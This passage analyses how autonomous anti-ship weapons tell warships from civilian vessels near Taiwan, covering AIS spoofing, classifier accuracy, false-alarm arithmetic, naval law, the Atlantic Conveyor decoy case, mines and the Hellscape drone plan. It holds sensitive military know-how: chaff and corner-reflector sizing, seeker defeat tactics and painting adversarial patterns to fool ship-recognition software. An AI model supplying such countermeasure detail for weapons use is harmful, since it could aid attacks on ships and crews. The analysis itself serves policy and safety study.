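Some of the boats probably belonged to the maritime militia, a fleet of fishing and other civilian-type vessels that China organises to support its forces. AMTI's *All Together Now* counted an average of 241 militia vessels a day at reefs in the South China Sea in 2025. Most don't reliably broadcast their identity, so AMTI counted ships 45–65 m long in satellite pictures, because few other vessels in those waters are that length. The same method would be far less reliable in the fishing grounds off China's coast, where many ordinary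 trawlers may be just as long.

China also plans to use civilian ferries and cargo ships. Military experts cited in a Reuters investigation (Taipei Times, 2025) estimate that China's landing ships can carry about 20,000 troops in a first attack, while an invasion of Taiwan would need at least 300,000. Reuters tracked six car ferries and six deck cargo ships to a landing exercise in August 2025. The cargo ships are about 90 m long, can unload straight onto a beach and are common in Asian commercial shipping. Chinese law lets the military commandeer them. A senior Taiwanese defence official doubted that such ships would survive, since even shoulder-fired missiles could hit them, but they could still add to the confusion.

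### What each sensor can tell apart

| Sensor | What it helps to distinguish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Large ships from small ones, and the rough layout of a ship if the image is sharp enough | The echo changes with the viewing angle, and a 90 m cargo ship is as long as a small warship |
| Radio receiver | Military radars from ordinary navigation radars | A warship can switch off its military radars and use only a navigation radar |
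| Infrared camera | A ship's outline and its hot engines and funnels | Fog and cloud hide the ship, and a ferry has the same outline whatever it carries |
| Receiver for AIS, the automatic identification system | The name, type, position and course that a ship reports about itself | The crew can switch AIS off or enter false information |

The size of a ship's radar echo is a particularly poor guide to what the ship is for. Many modern warships have sloping sides that reflect radar away from the sender, so a frigate can return a weaker echo than a smaller freighter. Combining sensors helps, and LRASM already compares radar signals with a heat image, but this helps little if the same feature of a ship causes errors in both.

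AIS broadcasts what a ship is, which could help weapons spare civilian vessels, but the broadcasts can be false. International guidelines require AIS on passenger ships and all ships over 300 gross tons, though fishing boats and warships might not carry it. *Silent Shadows* (O'Neil and Shats, 2026) describes several kinds of false AIS broadcast around China. In September 2025, a signal named "Russian Warship 532" moved with a fishing boat north of Taiwan, and the boat was probably sending it. Another fishing boat broadcast the identity of a law-enforcement ship for two months. In 2023, according to the Philippine Coast Guard, a Chinese coast guard ship changed its broadcast to that of a fishing vessel while following a Philippine ship.

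An enemy could easily fool a weapon that spared every ship broadcasting a civilian identity over AIS. But attacking every ship that broadcasts a military identity could sink fishing boats. AIS is more useful for prompting another check of a target than for justifying an attack.

### How well does software recognise ships?

Published research on ship recognition shows how much performance can fall when the ships or sensors are unfamiliar. Most of it concerns civilian types, so it doesn't directly measure how often software confuses a warship with a ferry.

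*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. The images came from two collections, with resolutions of about 1.5 m and about 20 m. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the three types, which stops a model from scoring well just by recognising the most common type. Guessing would score 33%. The best model reached 73.4% on the sharper images and 53.2% on the coarser ones.

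The models did much worse when the team trained them on one collection and tested them on the other. One model trained on the coarse images and tested on the sharp ones had an ordinary accuracy of 64.5% but a balanced accuracy of 33.3%, because it labelled almost every cargo ship correctly but got every tanker and fishing boat wrong.

Awais and colleagues also removed one type of ship from the training images and tested whether the models' uncertainty could identify it as unfamiliar. When they left out tankers, every model tended to be more confident about tankers in the sharp images than about the types it was trained on. Measuring how far an image lay from the training examples worked much better for those tankers, but was close to chance for tankers in the coarse images. A weapon therefore can't simply rely on its software to detect an unfamiliar type of ship.

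Classifiers usually score higher on photographs. *HullProbe* (2026) tested one that identified six types of civilian ship with 98.4% accuracy. The paper then replaced parts of a ship in the image, such as the hull, with the same parts from another ship. Replacing a single part was enough to change the label for 25% of the ships, and for 44% in another collection. The 25% comes from only 48 ships, and a ship cannot change its hull at sea. But China could load or modify a civilian ship so that it no longer looked like the training photographs.

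Sound recognition matters for mines and torpedoes. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) tested software only on clips from recordings not used in training. The best F1 score, which accounts for both missed ships and false identifications, was 0.72 out of 1. Published accuracies of 94.6% and 97.5% look far better, but accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, and using clips from the same recording in both training and testing can raise a score. The 0.72 is a better guide to performance on a ship that nobody has recorded before.

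### Twenty warships among 400 vessels

Even accurate software can make many mistakes if most of the ships it examines are civilian. Suppose an area contains 400 vessels, of which 20 are warships, and the software flags 95% of the warships and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian vessels. It therefore flags 19 warships and 19 of the 380 civilian vessels. If a weapon attacked each flagged vessel, half of the vessels attacked would be civilian.

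In general, if p is the share of vessels that are warships, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged vessels that really are warships is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The false-alarm rate has to fall to 1 in 380, or about 0.26%, to keep the expected number of wrongly flagged vessels to one. Proving this rate is also hard, because testers would have to show the software about 1,140 civilian vessels with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, and those vessels would have to resemble the ones it would encounter in war.

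| Situation | Warships flagged | Civilian vessels flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| 1% false alarms | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.26% false alarms | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Two sensors must agree, each with 5% false alarms and independent errors | 18 | 1 | 5% |
| Two sensors must agree, but the second repeats 40% of the first one's false alarms | 18 | 8 | 30% |
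| 5% false alarms, after 2,000 fishing boats arrive | 19 | 119 | 86% |
| 5% false alarms, with a cue to an area that holds the warships and only 20 civilian vessels | 19 | 1 | 5% |

Two mediocre sensors can match one excellent sensor, but only if their errors differ. A good cue to the target's location helps just as much. Sending the weapon to an area with 20 civilian vessels instead of 380 reduces errors as much as making the software 19 times better at rejecting civilian vessels. An in-flight update can therefore protect civilian ships too, although the enemy could undo this benefit by filling the smaller area with fishing boats.

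### When the law allows an attack

All of these figures rely on a division between warships and civilian ships that is simpler than the one in the law of naval warfare. The best-known summary of that law is the San Remo Manual, which a group of lawyers and naval officers completed in 1994. It isn't a treaty, and some navies' own manuals differ from it, but it gives a useful outline.

An attacker may target enemy warships at any time unless they have surrendered. The same applies to naval auxiliaries, which are other ships that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for government service. A ferry that China had commandeered to carry troops would probably count as an auxiliary, even if its hull, engines and perhaps crew were unchanged.

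An enemy merchant ship may normally be captured but not attacked. It becomes a target if it carries troops or military supplies, is armed heavily enough to damage a warship, sails in convoy with enemy warships, helps gather intelligence, lays mines, or resists being stopped and searched. US doctrine goes further than the manual and includes ships that help sustain the enemy's war effort, which could cover ships carrying some ordinary exports.

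Neutral merchant ships have more protection. An attacker with reasonable grounds to believe that one is breaking a blockade or carrying banned goods must first warn it, and may attack only if the ship then clearly resists or refuses to stop. Neutral ships can also become targets if they join the fighting or sail with enemy warships. A ship's flag doesn't prove who operates it, because 73% of the world's cargo vessels fly flags of convenience, according to a UN estimate cited by O'Neil and Shats. They describe a Hong Kong-owned tanker, flagged in Sierra Leone, that changed its AIS identity as it sailed away from Taiwan.

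Small coastal fishing boats are exempt from capture and attack while they do nothing but fish. They lose that protection if they support military activities, as O'Neil and Shats also note. A militia boat that reports the position of American ships may therefore be a target, while the boat fishing beside it is not. Larger trawlers that fish far from shore don't qualify for the coastal exemption, but they are still civilian vessels, so an attacker needs a reason to sink them. Under the manual, even a boat that has broken the conditions of its exemption may be attacked only if diverting or capturing it isn't feasible.

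These rules often depend on what a ship is doing, which a weapon can observe only in part. Its sensors might detect that a ferry is sailing among warships or unloading vehicles onto a beach. But they can't see troops inside a closed deck or tell a fisherman's call home from a military report. A weapon also can't establish that a ship has refused to stop unless somebody has ordered the ship to stop and waited for an answer. The law puts separate limits on mines, which can't distinguish ships by their conduct at all.

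The attacker must also take all feasible measures to find out whether civilian ships are in the area, and must cancel an attack if the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive. If the weapon has no communications link, people must do all the checking before launch, and after that the weapon can cancel the attack only in response to things its designers programmed it to recognise.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it is to establish a ship's conduct, even when people are in contact with it. During the US blockade of Iran, US forces attacked the *Settebello*, a Palau-flagged tanker, according to Labh's *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz* (2026). Three Indian sailors died. In The Statesman's *MT Settebello attack in Hormuz Strait*, the US military says the crew repeatedly failed to comply with directions, while the operator denies any connection with Iran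 and says the attack came without warning. But one of the dead sailors had told his family about two US Navy warnings, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Received two warnings from US Navy, dont worry* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Indian Crew Airlifted from Burning Tanker Disabled by US Forces off Oman* reports that the US Treasury had sanctioned the ship under an earlier name for carrying Iranian oil.

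The answers to these questions depend on trading records and on what both sides said over the radio, which no picture of the tanker could have shown. The sanctions alone didn't make the ship a lawful target, and a warning matters only if the crew received it and had time to obey.

### Would a distant operator do better?

People also make deadly mistakes with good equipment. In July 1988, five months before the *Jagvivek* accident, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing 290 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Pentagon leaders thought the stress of combat had probably contributed to the crew's failure to identify the airliner.

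Crews can make worse mistakes when they have poor information about what is around them. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter that was returning to its carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes how a helicopter landing reduced the ship's radar coverage, while its system for identifying friendly aircraft and the radar on an airborne warning aircraft both malfunctioned. The returning fighters appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts. The crew also didn't understand the plan for the fighters' return, which might have helped them identify the contacts.

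Even a crew close enough to see another ship may not be able to tell who is aboard. In 2008 an Indian frigate identified a trawler in the Gulf of Aden as a pirate ship and sank it after the pirates on board fired. The trawler was a hijacked Thai fishing vessel, and nearly all of its 16 crew are thought to have died. The frigate's crew had correctly judged that the people firing were hostile, but didn't know about the hostages.

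An operator could still reduce the errors in the 400-vessel example. Suppose the operator reviews the 38 flagged vessels, rejects 80% of the 19 civilian ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the warships. That leaves 17 warships and 4 civilian vessels. If the pictures are so poor that the operator mostly accepts the software's labels and rejects only 20% of the civilian vessels, 15 of them remain. To leave only one, the operator would have to reject 18 of the 19.

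The number of mistakes an operator catches probably depends less on eyesight than on what else the operator knows. An operator who sees only the same blurred picture as the software may make the same mistake, and even a clear picture of a ferry doesn't show its cargo. But an operator can compare the picture with earlier sightings, ask another ship for a closer look, or find out whether a convoy has left port. Software could use some of this information too, if operators loaded it before launch or could send it over the link.

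In August 2026, a patrol aircraft from the Taiwanese company Apex found a fishing boat, a Chinese coast guard cutter and a research vessel within a radius of roughly 10 nautical miles off Taiwan's Pacific coast. The aircraft had infrared pictures, AIS data and a radar that could detect objects as small as 900 cm². Even so, the company's security director said it couldn't tell from a single tracking like this what the vessels' missions were or whether they were working together, according to The Straits Times' *China militia boat spotted for first time off Taiwan's east coast* (2026). Taiwanese officials identified the fishing boat as part of the militia fleet, which they were already tracking. MarineLink's *China Militia Boats Expand 'Battlefield Prep', says Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's coast guard sent a patrol boat to drive it away. This response would have done little harm if the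 officials had been wrong.

Someone may have had enough information to keep the missile from hitting the *Jagvivek*. If the captain's account is right, the range was in contact with his ship 40 minutes before the hit. An operator who knew where the freighter and the hulk were, and had a way to abort the missile, could have prevented the accident without seeing either ship.

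## Decoys: the loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

In a war, ships under attack use decoys to divert missiles, which may then hit another ship. The Harpoon hit the *Jagvivek* without anyone trying to divert it. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, Argentine jets fired two Exocet missiles at a British naval group. The missiles hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, and twelve men died.

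### The attack

Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the ship, gives the fullest reconstruction in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, combining warships' logs and declassified reports with witnesses' recollections. Argentina hoped to sink one of the two British aircraft carriers, *Hermes* and *Invincible*. It had estimated their position by tracking British jets returning to them. Two Super Étendard jets refuelled in the air, which the British thought they couldn't do, and approached from the northwest at low altitude without transmitting. They climbed twice to search by radar. The second time, the pilots saw two large ships behind a smaller one, chose the largest and fired their missiles from just under 30 miles away.

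The Exocets flew 10–15 m above the sea at about 10 miles a minute. They had no link to the jets, and their seekers stayed off until they were about five miles from the target's expected position. *The Exocet Threat* explains that the late switch-on was meant to keep ships from distracting the missile on the way. It also left each missile only about half a minute to find its target.

The British had about two minutes to respond after detecting the launch. The small frigate *Ambuscade* fired three shells of chaff, fine metallic strips that reflect radar, to one side of the missiles' path. *Hermes* turned its bow towards the missiles to look smaller on radar, and fired chaff that the wind carried away from it. The *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff. There had been no time to fit launchers, and officials had argued over whether arming a civilian ship was legal. Its captain was supposed to point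 the stern at the missiles, because containers near the bow held cluster bombs. Instead, *Hermes* ordered the ship to turn onto a course of 040°, which would put it side-on to them.

Brooks thinks the missiles' seekers locked on to chaff for a moment, lost it as the missiles flew through it, and searched again. *Hermes* and the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* were ahead of them, *Hermes* bow-on and the *Atlantic Conveyor* showing much more of its side. The missiles turned left and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. The fire destroyed ten helicopters, which British troops needed to cross the islands, and the ship sank three days later.

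### Where the accounts disagree

Nobody recorded what the seekers detected, so every explanation relies on how the missiles appeared to move. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, thought the pilots had fired at *Ambuscade*. The pilots said they had aimed at a large warship. About an hour after the attack, a situation report from *Hermes*, catalogued as the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, described both missiles as fired at *Hermes*. A defence minister told Parliament, more vaguely, that the missiles had failed to acquire a warship and had locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

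It is also unclear which ship's chaff, if any, affected the missiles. Brooks credits *Ambuscade* and perhaps *Hermes*, while former crew of another frigate, *Alacrity*, told the website Think Defence that theirs had confused the missiles. A sailor's diary quoted there says the chaff "worked for a second" before the missiles locked on again. But the seekers might have found the container ship on their first search, without ever locking on to chaff. The missiles' late change of course fits the chaff explanation better but doesn't prove it.

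Woodward wrote that the captain had tried to turn the ship's stern to the missiles, but the official inquiry found that he was obeying an order from *Hermes*. The website *Atlantic Conveyor*, which presents Brooks's research, considers four explanations for the order: hiding the ship among drifting chaff, moving it out of the search area, using it as a spare target, or a mistake. Woodward remarked in his war diary that "using merchant vessels as spare targets" was probably not a good idea, and he later denied that he would ever have authorised it. The captain of *Hermes* couldn't explain the order. Brooks suspects that somebody meant "turn 40° to port", which would have pointed the stern at the missiles, but sent "turn to port onto 040°". This is plausible, but no record of the intended order supports it.

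How much the mistake mattered depends on how far the ship had turned. To the missiles, it would have appeared about 28 m wide stern-on and 212 m wide side-on. Brooks infers from the drifting smoke that it was nearly side-on. The inquiry, as quoted by Think Defence, put its heading at about 090° when the missiles hit. On that heading it would have appeared about 160 m wide, the same as before the turn, because it had turned past the safe, stern-on course. On either account, it was a far larger target than if it had stopped turning when it was stern-on.

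### Before and after lock-on

Decoys can be used in two ways, and the British tried both. The first is distraction, which takes place before the missile's seeker locks on. The defender puts false targets in the area the seeker is about to search, hoping it finds one of them before it finds the ship. *Ambuscade* fired its shells for this purpose. The decoys can be far from the ship, but the defender has to know that a missile is coming and roughly where its seeker will search.

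A ship uses seduction after a radar seeker has locked on to it. By then, the seeker usually ignores echoes from other distances and directions. If it accepts only those within 150 m of the ship's distance, for example, a chaff cloud 1 km farther away has no effect. The decoy has to start close enough for its echo to merge with the ship's, return a stronger signal, and then separate from the ship while the seeker follows the decoy. Alternatively, the defender can jam the seeker until it loses the ship, but the seeker may find the same ship again unless a decoy is already in place.

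### What each decoy imitates

| Decoy | What the seeker detects | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chaff | A large radar echo | It drifts with the wind and has no hot engines |
| Floating reflector | A strong, lasting radar echo | The echo comes from a single point, with no hull around it |
| Hovering radio decoy | Copies of the missile's own radar pulses | It is in the air, and a camera sees no ship there |
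| Flare or other heat source | A bright spot in infrared | It has the wrong temperature or shape, and little radar echo |
| False radio signals | A warship's radar, or echoes from ships that don't exist | There is no matching ship in the other sensors |
| Painted or altered outline | A misleading picture | Paint doesn't change the ship's length or its radar echo |

Chaff strips work best when they are half as long as the radar's wavelength, so strips used against a seeker with a 3 cm wavelength should be 1.5 cm long. Each strip reflects very little, so matching a ship with a radar cross-section (a measure of echo strength) of 10,000 m² takes roughly 74 million strips. If they are made of metal-coated glass 0.025 mm thick, together they weigh only about 1.4 kg.

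A reflector achieves the same with three metal plates that meet at right angles and send radar waves back where they came from. If each of the inner edges has length a and the radar's wavelength is λ, the largest cross-section of a reflector with triangular plates is

σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ²

A corner reflector with 1 m edges has a radar cross-section of about 4,700 m² at a wavelength of 3 cm. Doubling the edges multiplies the cross-section by 16, to about 74,000 m², which is comparable to that of a large ship. A fishing boat could carry several of these reflectors. They need no power and, unlike chaff, can last for days.

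Nulka, an Australian and American decoy, is a small hovering rocket that carries what Defense.info's *Updating the Nulka Anti-Ship Defense System* describes as a radio repeater. It sends amplified radar pulses back to the missile. L3Harris, which makes its motor, says the false return first overlaps the ship's and then moves slowly away. This technique is called seduction, and unlike chaff, Nulka does not drift with the wind. Some newer decoys can be used for both distraction and seduction. Mönch lists both modes for C-GEM, an Israeli decoy that can steer its beam electronically.

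Heat decoys work best on simple seekers that steer towards the brightest spot. A seeker that forms an image can reject a flare because the flare looks nothing like a ship, so the defender needs a larger decoy with roughly a ship's shape and temperature.

A transmitter can also imitate a warship's radar to attract a missile that homes in on radar signals. Other transmitters create false echoes, but these become less convincing as the missile approaches. If the transmitter's power is constant, its signal at the missile's seeker becomes 100 times stronger as the distance shrinks from 10 km to 1 km, while a real ship's echo becomes 10,000 times stronger because the radar pulse travels a shorter distance both ways.

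### Combining sensors

Missiles such as LRASM, which compare radar signals with a heat image, make most decoys much less useful on their own. Chaff doesn't transmit like a warship, and a flare doesn't look like a hull in a heat image. To deceive all the sensors, the defender has to produce the right radar echo, radio signals and heat in the same place, moving at a believable speed. An old ship or a large uncrewed boat could do this, but it costs far more than a chaff rocket.

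The missile's designer also has to decide what the missile should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose radar, a radio receiver and an infrared camera each recognise a real warship 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Requiring all three to agree makes a decoy harder to build, but the missile then recognises a real warship only 73% of the time, and the warship can defeat it by switching off its own radar. If any two are enough, the missile recognises the warship 97% of the time, but a boat with a good reflector and a convincing heat source could pass as a warship.

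### Fooling image-recognition software

The camera is often the last check, so attackers have a strong incentive to deceive its software. They can calculate which small changes to a picture most reduce the software's confidence in the right label, then print or paint those changes on the real object. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The targeted software mistook it for the same wrong sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

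In the *HullProbe* test, the closest of these experiments to ships, replacing one part of a ship in a picture often changed the software's label. This suggests that ship classifiers can depend too much on one feature, though the stickers are better evidence that an attack can work outdoors. Neither experiment tested a missile's seeker.

A pattern on a ship would have to work despite spray, changing light and a moving viewpoint. Its shapes would also have to be several metres across, because a cheap camera with a 60° field of view and an image 1,000 pixels wide records only one pixel for every 1.15 m at 1 km, and much finer detail blurs away. A crew could paint the shapes in port or build them from panels, much as Russia painted the ends of a frigate black in 2023 to make it look shorter.

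The bigger obstacle is not knowing which software to attack. A pattern designed for one program often works less well on another, and the attacker can't test it on a missile it doesn't have. Capturing one would help a great deal, which is another reason to fit weapons like Ukraine's drone boats with self-destruct systems. Cheap drones that rely on a single camera and widely available software are probably the most vulnerable, and a defender would also build these in the largest numbers.

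### Chinese decoys

China's navy already uses conventional decoys. A photograph from its defence ministry, reproduced by Mönch, shows short-range seduction chaff from the 726-4 launcher. OODA Loop's *China is working on a jammer to send missiles after ‘ghost’ fleet* describes a Chinese simulation of a more ambitious system, in which four electronic devices circled one warship and made it look like eight to a missile's radar. If each missile picked one of the eight echoes at random, an attacker would have to fire six to have a better than even chance of hitting the ship. In practice, a missile with an infrared camera might reject the seven false ships once it got close.

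The militia may be the more practical threat. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese militia vessels in an invasion to carry "corner reflectors, false radio signals, false heat sources" and draw fire away from more valuable ships. The equipment is cheap, and a fishing boat has room for all of it and moves like a real ship. Its outline would still give it away to a good camera in clear weather, but it could be a very effective decoy in fog or against a missile that relies mainly on radar. Some Chinese fishing boats already send false identity signals, which the Institute for the Study of War regards as tests of Taiwan's responses, according to the Taipei Times.

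CIMSEC's *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense* proposes that the US Navy prepare a similar defense against Chinese missiles by storing radar reflectors and small jammers in peacetime.

### Would a person have noticed?

A person watching through the Exocets' seekers would probably not have saved the *Atlantic Conveyor*, because they would have had only half a minute to act and would have seen radar echoes, not pictures. People with better equipment misread the same attack. Operators on *Hermes* reported that the missiles had locked on to *Hermes*. Six Sea Dart missiles from *Invincible* then exploded near *Hermes*, and Brooks thinks their target was probably *Hermes*'s chaff.

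Even with a clear picture, an Argentine operator who recognised the *Atlantic Conveyor* could reasonably have let the attack continue. The ship was carrying military helicopters and bombs, and the commander of British land forces later called its destruction the most serious loss of the war.

A person has a better chance of spotting a decoy when the weapon is slow. A drone boat at 75 km/h takes more than seven minutes to cover five nautical miles, long enough for an operator to get a second picture or check whether a contact appeared suddenly, as chaff does. A person is also more likely than software to notice a trick the software was not programmed to expect, such as a trawler with metal plates stacked on its deck.

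### Where the missile goes next

A decoy protects the ship that uses it but doesn't stop the missile, which may have enough fuel left to find another target. In a hypothetical attack, decoys draw off eight of ten missiles, and each of the eight then has a one-in-four chance of hitting a merchant ship. On average, two merchant ships are hit, even though nobody aimed at them and the defenders' use of chaff was a lawful way to deceive an enemy. The chance of hitting a merchant ship might be higher around Taiwan, where civilian vessels would greatly outnumber warships.

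The *Atlantic Conveyor* was probably a lawful target, since the British government had requisitioned it for military use. But the missiles' seekers could not detect that, and would have responded the same way to a neutral container ship of the same size. If commanders respond to militia decoys by loosening the criteria for an attack, so that their missiles don't reject disguised warships, ordinary trawlers nearby are more likely to be hit.

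Designers can reduce this harm by limiting what a missile does after it loses its lock. It can destroy itself, as an early Harpoon does when it finds no target, or search only a small area around the ship it was tracking. If the minister was right that the *Atlantic Conveyor* lay at the edge of the Exocets' search area, a slightly narrower search might have missed it. But these limits also make a missile easier to defeat with chaff, so a navy with few missiles would be tempted to let them keep searching.

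## Weapons confined to an area: sea mines and the kill boxes proposed off Taiwan

Sea mines have attacked ships without a communications link for well over a century. Once a crew has laid a mine, usually nobody can approve or stop its attack. People control a mine mainly by deciding where to put it and, with some models, how long it stays live. A recent proposal for defending Taiwan would control drones in much the same way.

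The simplest mines explode when a hull touches them. Influence mines, the main modern type, react to a ship's magnetic field, its sound or the change in water pressure as it passes. Some can be set to explode only after a certain number of ships have gone by.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

The main treaty on mines is the eighth Hague Convention of 1907. Its drafters thought banning contact mines was impossible, so they restricted them. In the text published by the US State Department, a drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

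This is an early rule on lost-link behaviour, and it requires the weapon to stop. The time limit also keeps a drifting mine within a small area. In a 2-knot current, a live mine would drift 3.7 km in an hour and nearly 90 km in a day. A missile that follows a decoy and then homes in on another ship poses the same danger that the torpedo rule addresses, but the rule doesn't cover missiles.

The limits on moored mines are looser. States must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless "within a limited time", but the treaty sets no deadline. If the mines are no longer being watched, the state that laid them must announce the danger zone as soon as the military situation permits. States may not lay contact mines off enemy coasts and ports with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping, but they can get around this by claiming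 a military purpose as well.

The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* records that China joined in 1917, but governments would probably dispute whether that binds Taiwan. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and effectively does not cover influence mines. It concludes that the treaty has nevertheless influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

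### Mines that fire torpedoes

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", waited in deep water and listened for submarines. Aircraft or submarines laid the mines in barriers, and each mine carried a library of acoustic signatures, according to Military Periscope. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by veterans of a Navy patrol squadron, says the mine could tell a submarine's sound from a surface ship's. When it detected a submarine, it released a torpedo that attacked only submerged targets.

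Limiting CAPTOR to submerged targets protected merchant ships well, because hardly any civilian vessels travel under water. It protected neutral or friendly submarines less well. The torpedo could also travel some distance from the mine, so the danger zone was larger than the minefield.

The Navy withdrew CAPTOR in 2001 and began a successor called Hammerhead in 2018, according to Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare*. Scott's *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* says an underwater drone would lay several of these mines at a time, openly or in secret, and each mine would fire a newer torpedo at submarines. The Navy asked for five prototypes, with an option for up to 80 more. Laying mines in secret makes it harder to warn other countries about them, because the enemy could also read a public notice of the danger zone and learn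 where to look.

### The Hellscape proposal

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. In February 2026 Pettyjohn and Campbell reworked this into a plan that Taiwan could carry out alone. They point out that US forces based outside Taiwan would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer drones.

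The idea has attracted interest in Taiwan. The Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (2026) describes aerial, surface and underwater drones flooding a ring around the island. In June, Taiwan's cabinet proposed spending $6.6 billion on up to 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 drone boats, according to *Taiwan Budget Calls for $6.6B for Attack Drones, Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Lariosa, 2026). The defence ministry said these systems could help missiles, boats and drones detect and attack hostile naval forces, but this doesn't show that the ministry has adopted Pettyjohn and Campbell's rules for choosing targets.

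| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | How they get their targets |
|---|---|---|
| 80–40 km | Long-range attack drones, anti-ship missiles, drone boats, underwater drones | The weapons attack ships they find with their own sensors |
| 40–5 km | Mines, and salvos of 15–20 attack drones | A passing ship sets off a mine; the plan leaves open how the drones choose |
| 5 km to the shore | Small drones, short-range missiles and rockets | Soldiers can see the landing craft and choose among them |
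| The beach | Mines, small drones and anti-tank weapons | Mostly soldiers nearby |

In the outer layer, Pettyjohn and Campbell would flood the area with weapons that "engage any ship that they encounter" instead of tracking individual ships. Picking out the most valuable ships would take live tracks and long-range communications, which they think Taiwan shouldn't count on. Under the US definitions, the weapons would be autonomous unless an operator had selected the whole group of ships beforehand.

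The weapons would still need to receive the fleet's general position, speed and heading. A drone flying at 60,000 feet (18,300 m), 200 km east of Taiwan, could supply this information. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that it could see the whole strait from there, which is consistent with the view of about 557 km given by the horizon formula. Small underwater drones could also wait along the fleet's route and send short reports.

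Attack drones with a range of at least 300 km would fly to the area and circle while searching. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that the camera guidance common in Ukraine would work at sea. They want a small radar seeker instead, though they acknowledge it would lock on to any ship. Drone boats would follow planned routes and use cameras and radar to find targets inside kill boxes, defined areas in which weapons may attack. A range of about 750 km would let the boats start from Taiwan's east coast and approach the fleet from several directions.

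Underwater drones could match a ship's sound or magnetic field to a stored description, or count ships before striking. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect counting to improve the chance of hitting a valuable ship. Counting works if minesweepers and escorts come first and troop carriers follow. But it doesn't help avoid civilian ships if they are mixed in at random, because the tenth ship is as likely to be civilian as the first.

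Even in this plan, people choose most targets close to shore. In the last 5 km, operators pick the landing craft and the drones need only terminal guidance. The case for weapons that select ships on their own applies mainly farther from shore.

Pettyjohn and Campbell may be ruling out the link too early there as well. By the horizon formula, an antenna on a 1,000 m hillside can reach a low boat about 133 km away. Even if the hill is 40 km inland, that range covers the whole outer layer. Jamming near the fleet could block the signal, but until a boat got that close, it might still receive a new cue or an order to abort.

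### Ten ships from 150 weapons

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon missiles would damage about ten ships. They assume that the Harpoons have neither GPS nor updates near the target. They reach the estimate by multiplying the number of weapons by four assumed probabilities.

| Assumption | Attack drones | Harpoons |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon works | 50% | 90% |
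| It gets through the defences and hits a ship | 50% | 50% |
| No other weapon has already hit that ship | 50% | 50% |
| The hit disables or sinks the ship | 20% | 70% |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 of 100 weapons | 7.9 of 50 weapons |

Small errors in these guesses compound. If all four probabilities are a fifth lower than guessed for both weapons, the total falls from 10.4 ships to 4.3.

Under the third assumption, half of the hits are on ships that another weapon has already hit, partly because the weapons can't divide up the targets without communication links. If they could coordinate well enough to raise the share of hits on new ships from 50% to 80%, the same raid would damage roughly 17 ships.

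The calculation also treats every ship as equally valuable, although Pettyjohn and Campbell expect militia boats with decoys to sail with the fleet. If two such boats accompanied every valuable ship and the weapons hit them all at the same rate, only three or four of the ten damaged ships would be valuable. China has more than 140 major warships, so Taiwan would need many raids.

A raid can be worthwhile even if it hits few valuable ships, because it uses up the fleet's defensive missiles and disrupts the timing of the landing. The transports would have to cross the strait several times to deliver the whole force, so damaging one on its first trip also prevents its later trips.

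### Are fully autonomous weapons necessary?

Rosenbach, Lee and Russell make a broader case for autonomy in the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (2025). They too expect China to open an invasion by attacking communications, and they conclude that defending Taiwan will require fully autonomous weapons, which can complete missions without human control where communication is impossible. They also think the need for these weapons becomes more urgent as defences against drones improve, since jamming has already made drones in Ukraine less effective.

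Their weapons would need far more sophisticated software than the ones in the Hellscape plan. It would have to recognise targets, interpret the behaviour of ships and people, adapt to a changing battle and apply the laws of war. A Hellscape drone needs little more than a radar that can find a ship. Taiwan could therefore have Hellscape drones much sooner, but their safety would depend almost entirely on where and when Taiwan used them.

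Rosenbach, Lee and Russell acknowledged in February 2025 that suitable weapons were at least five years away. AI has improved quickly since then, which may shorten the wait, but batteries also limit the drones. In their example, a 20 kg helicopter drone with a 6 kg battery flies only about 25 km. They also warned that the software's decisions would be too complex for people to understand, and that an arms race could favour China, which can build more drones for less money.

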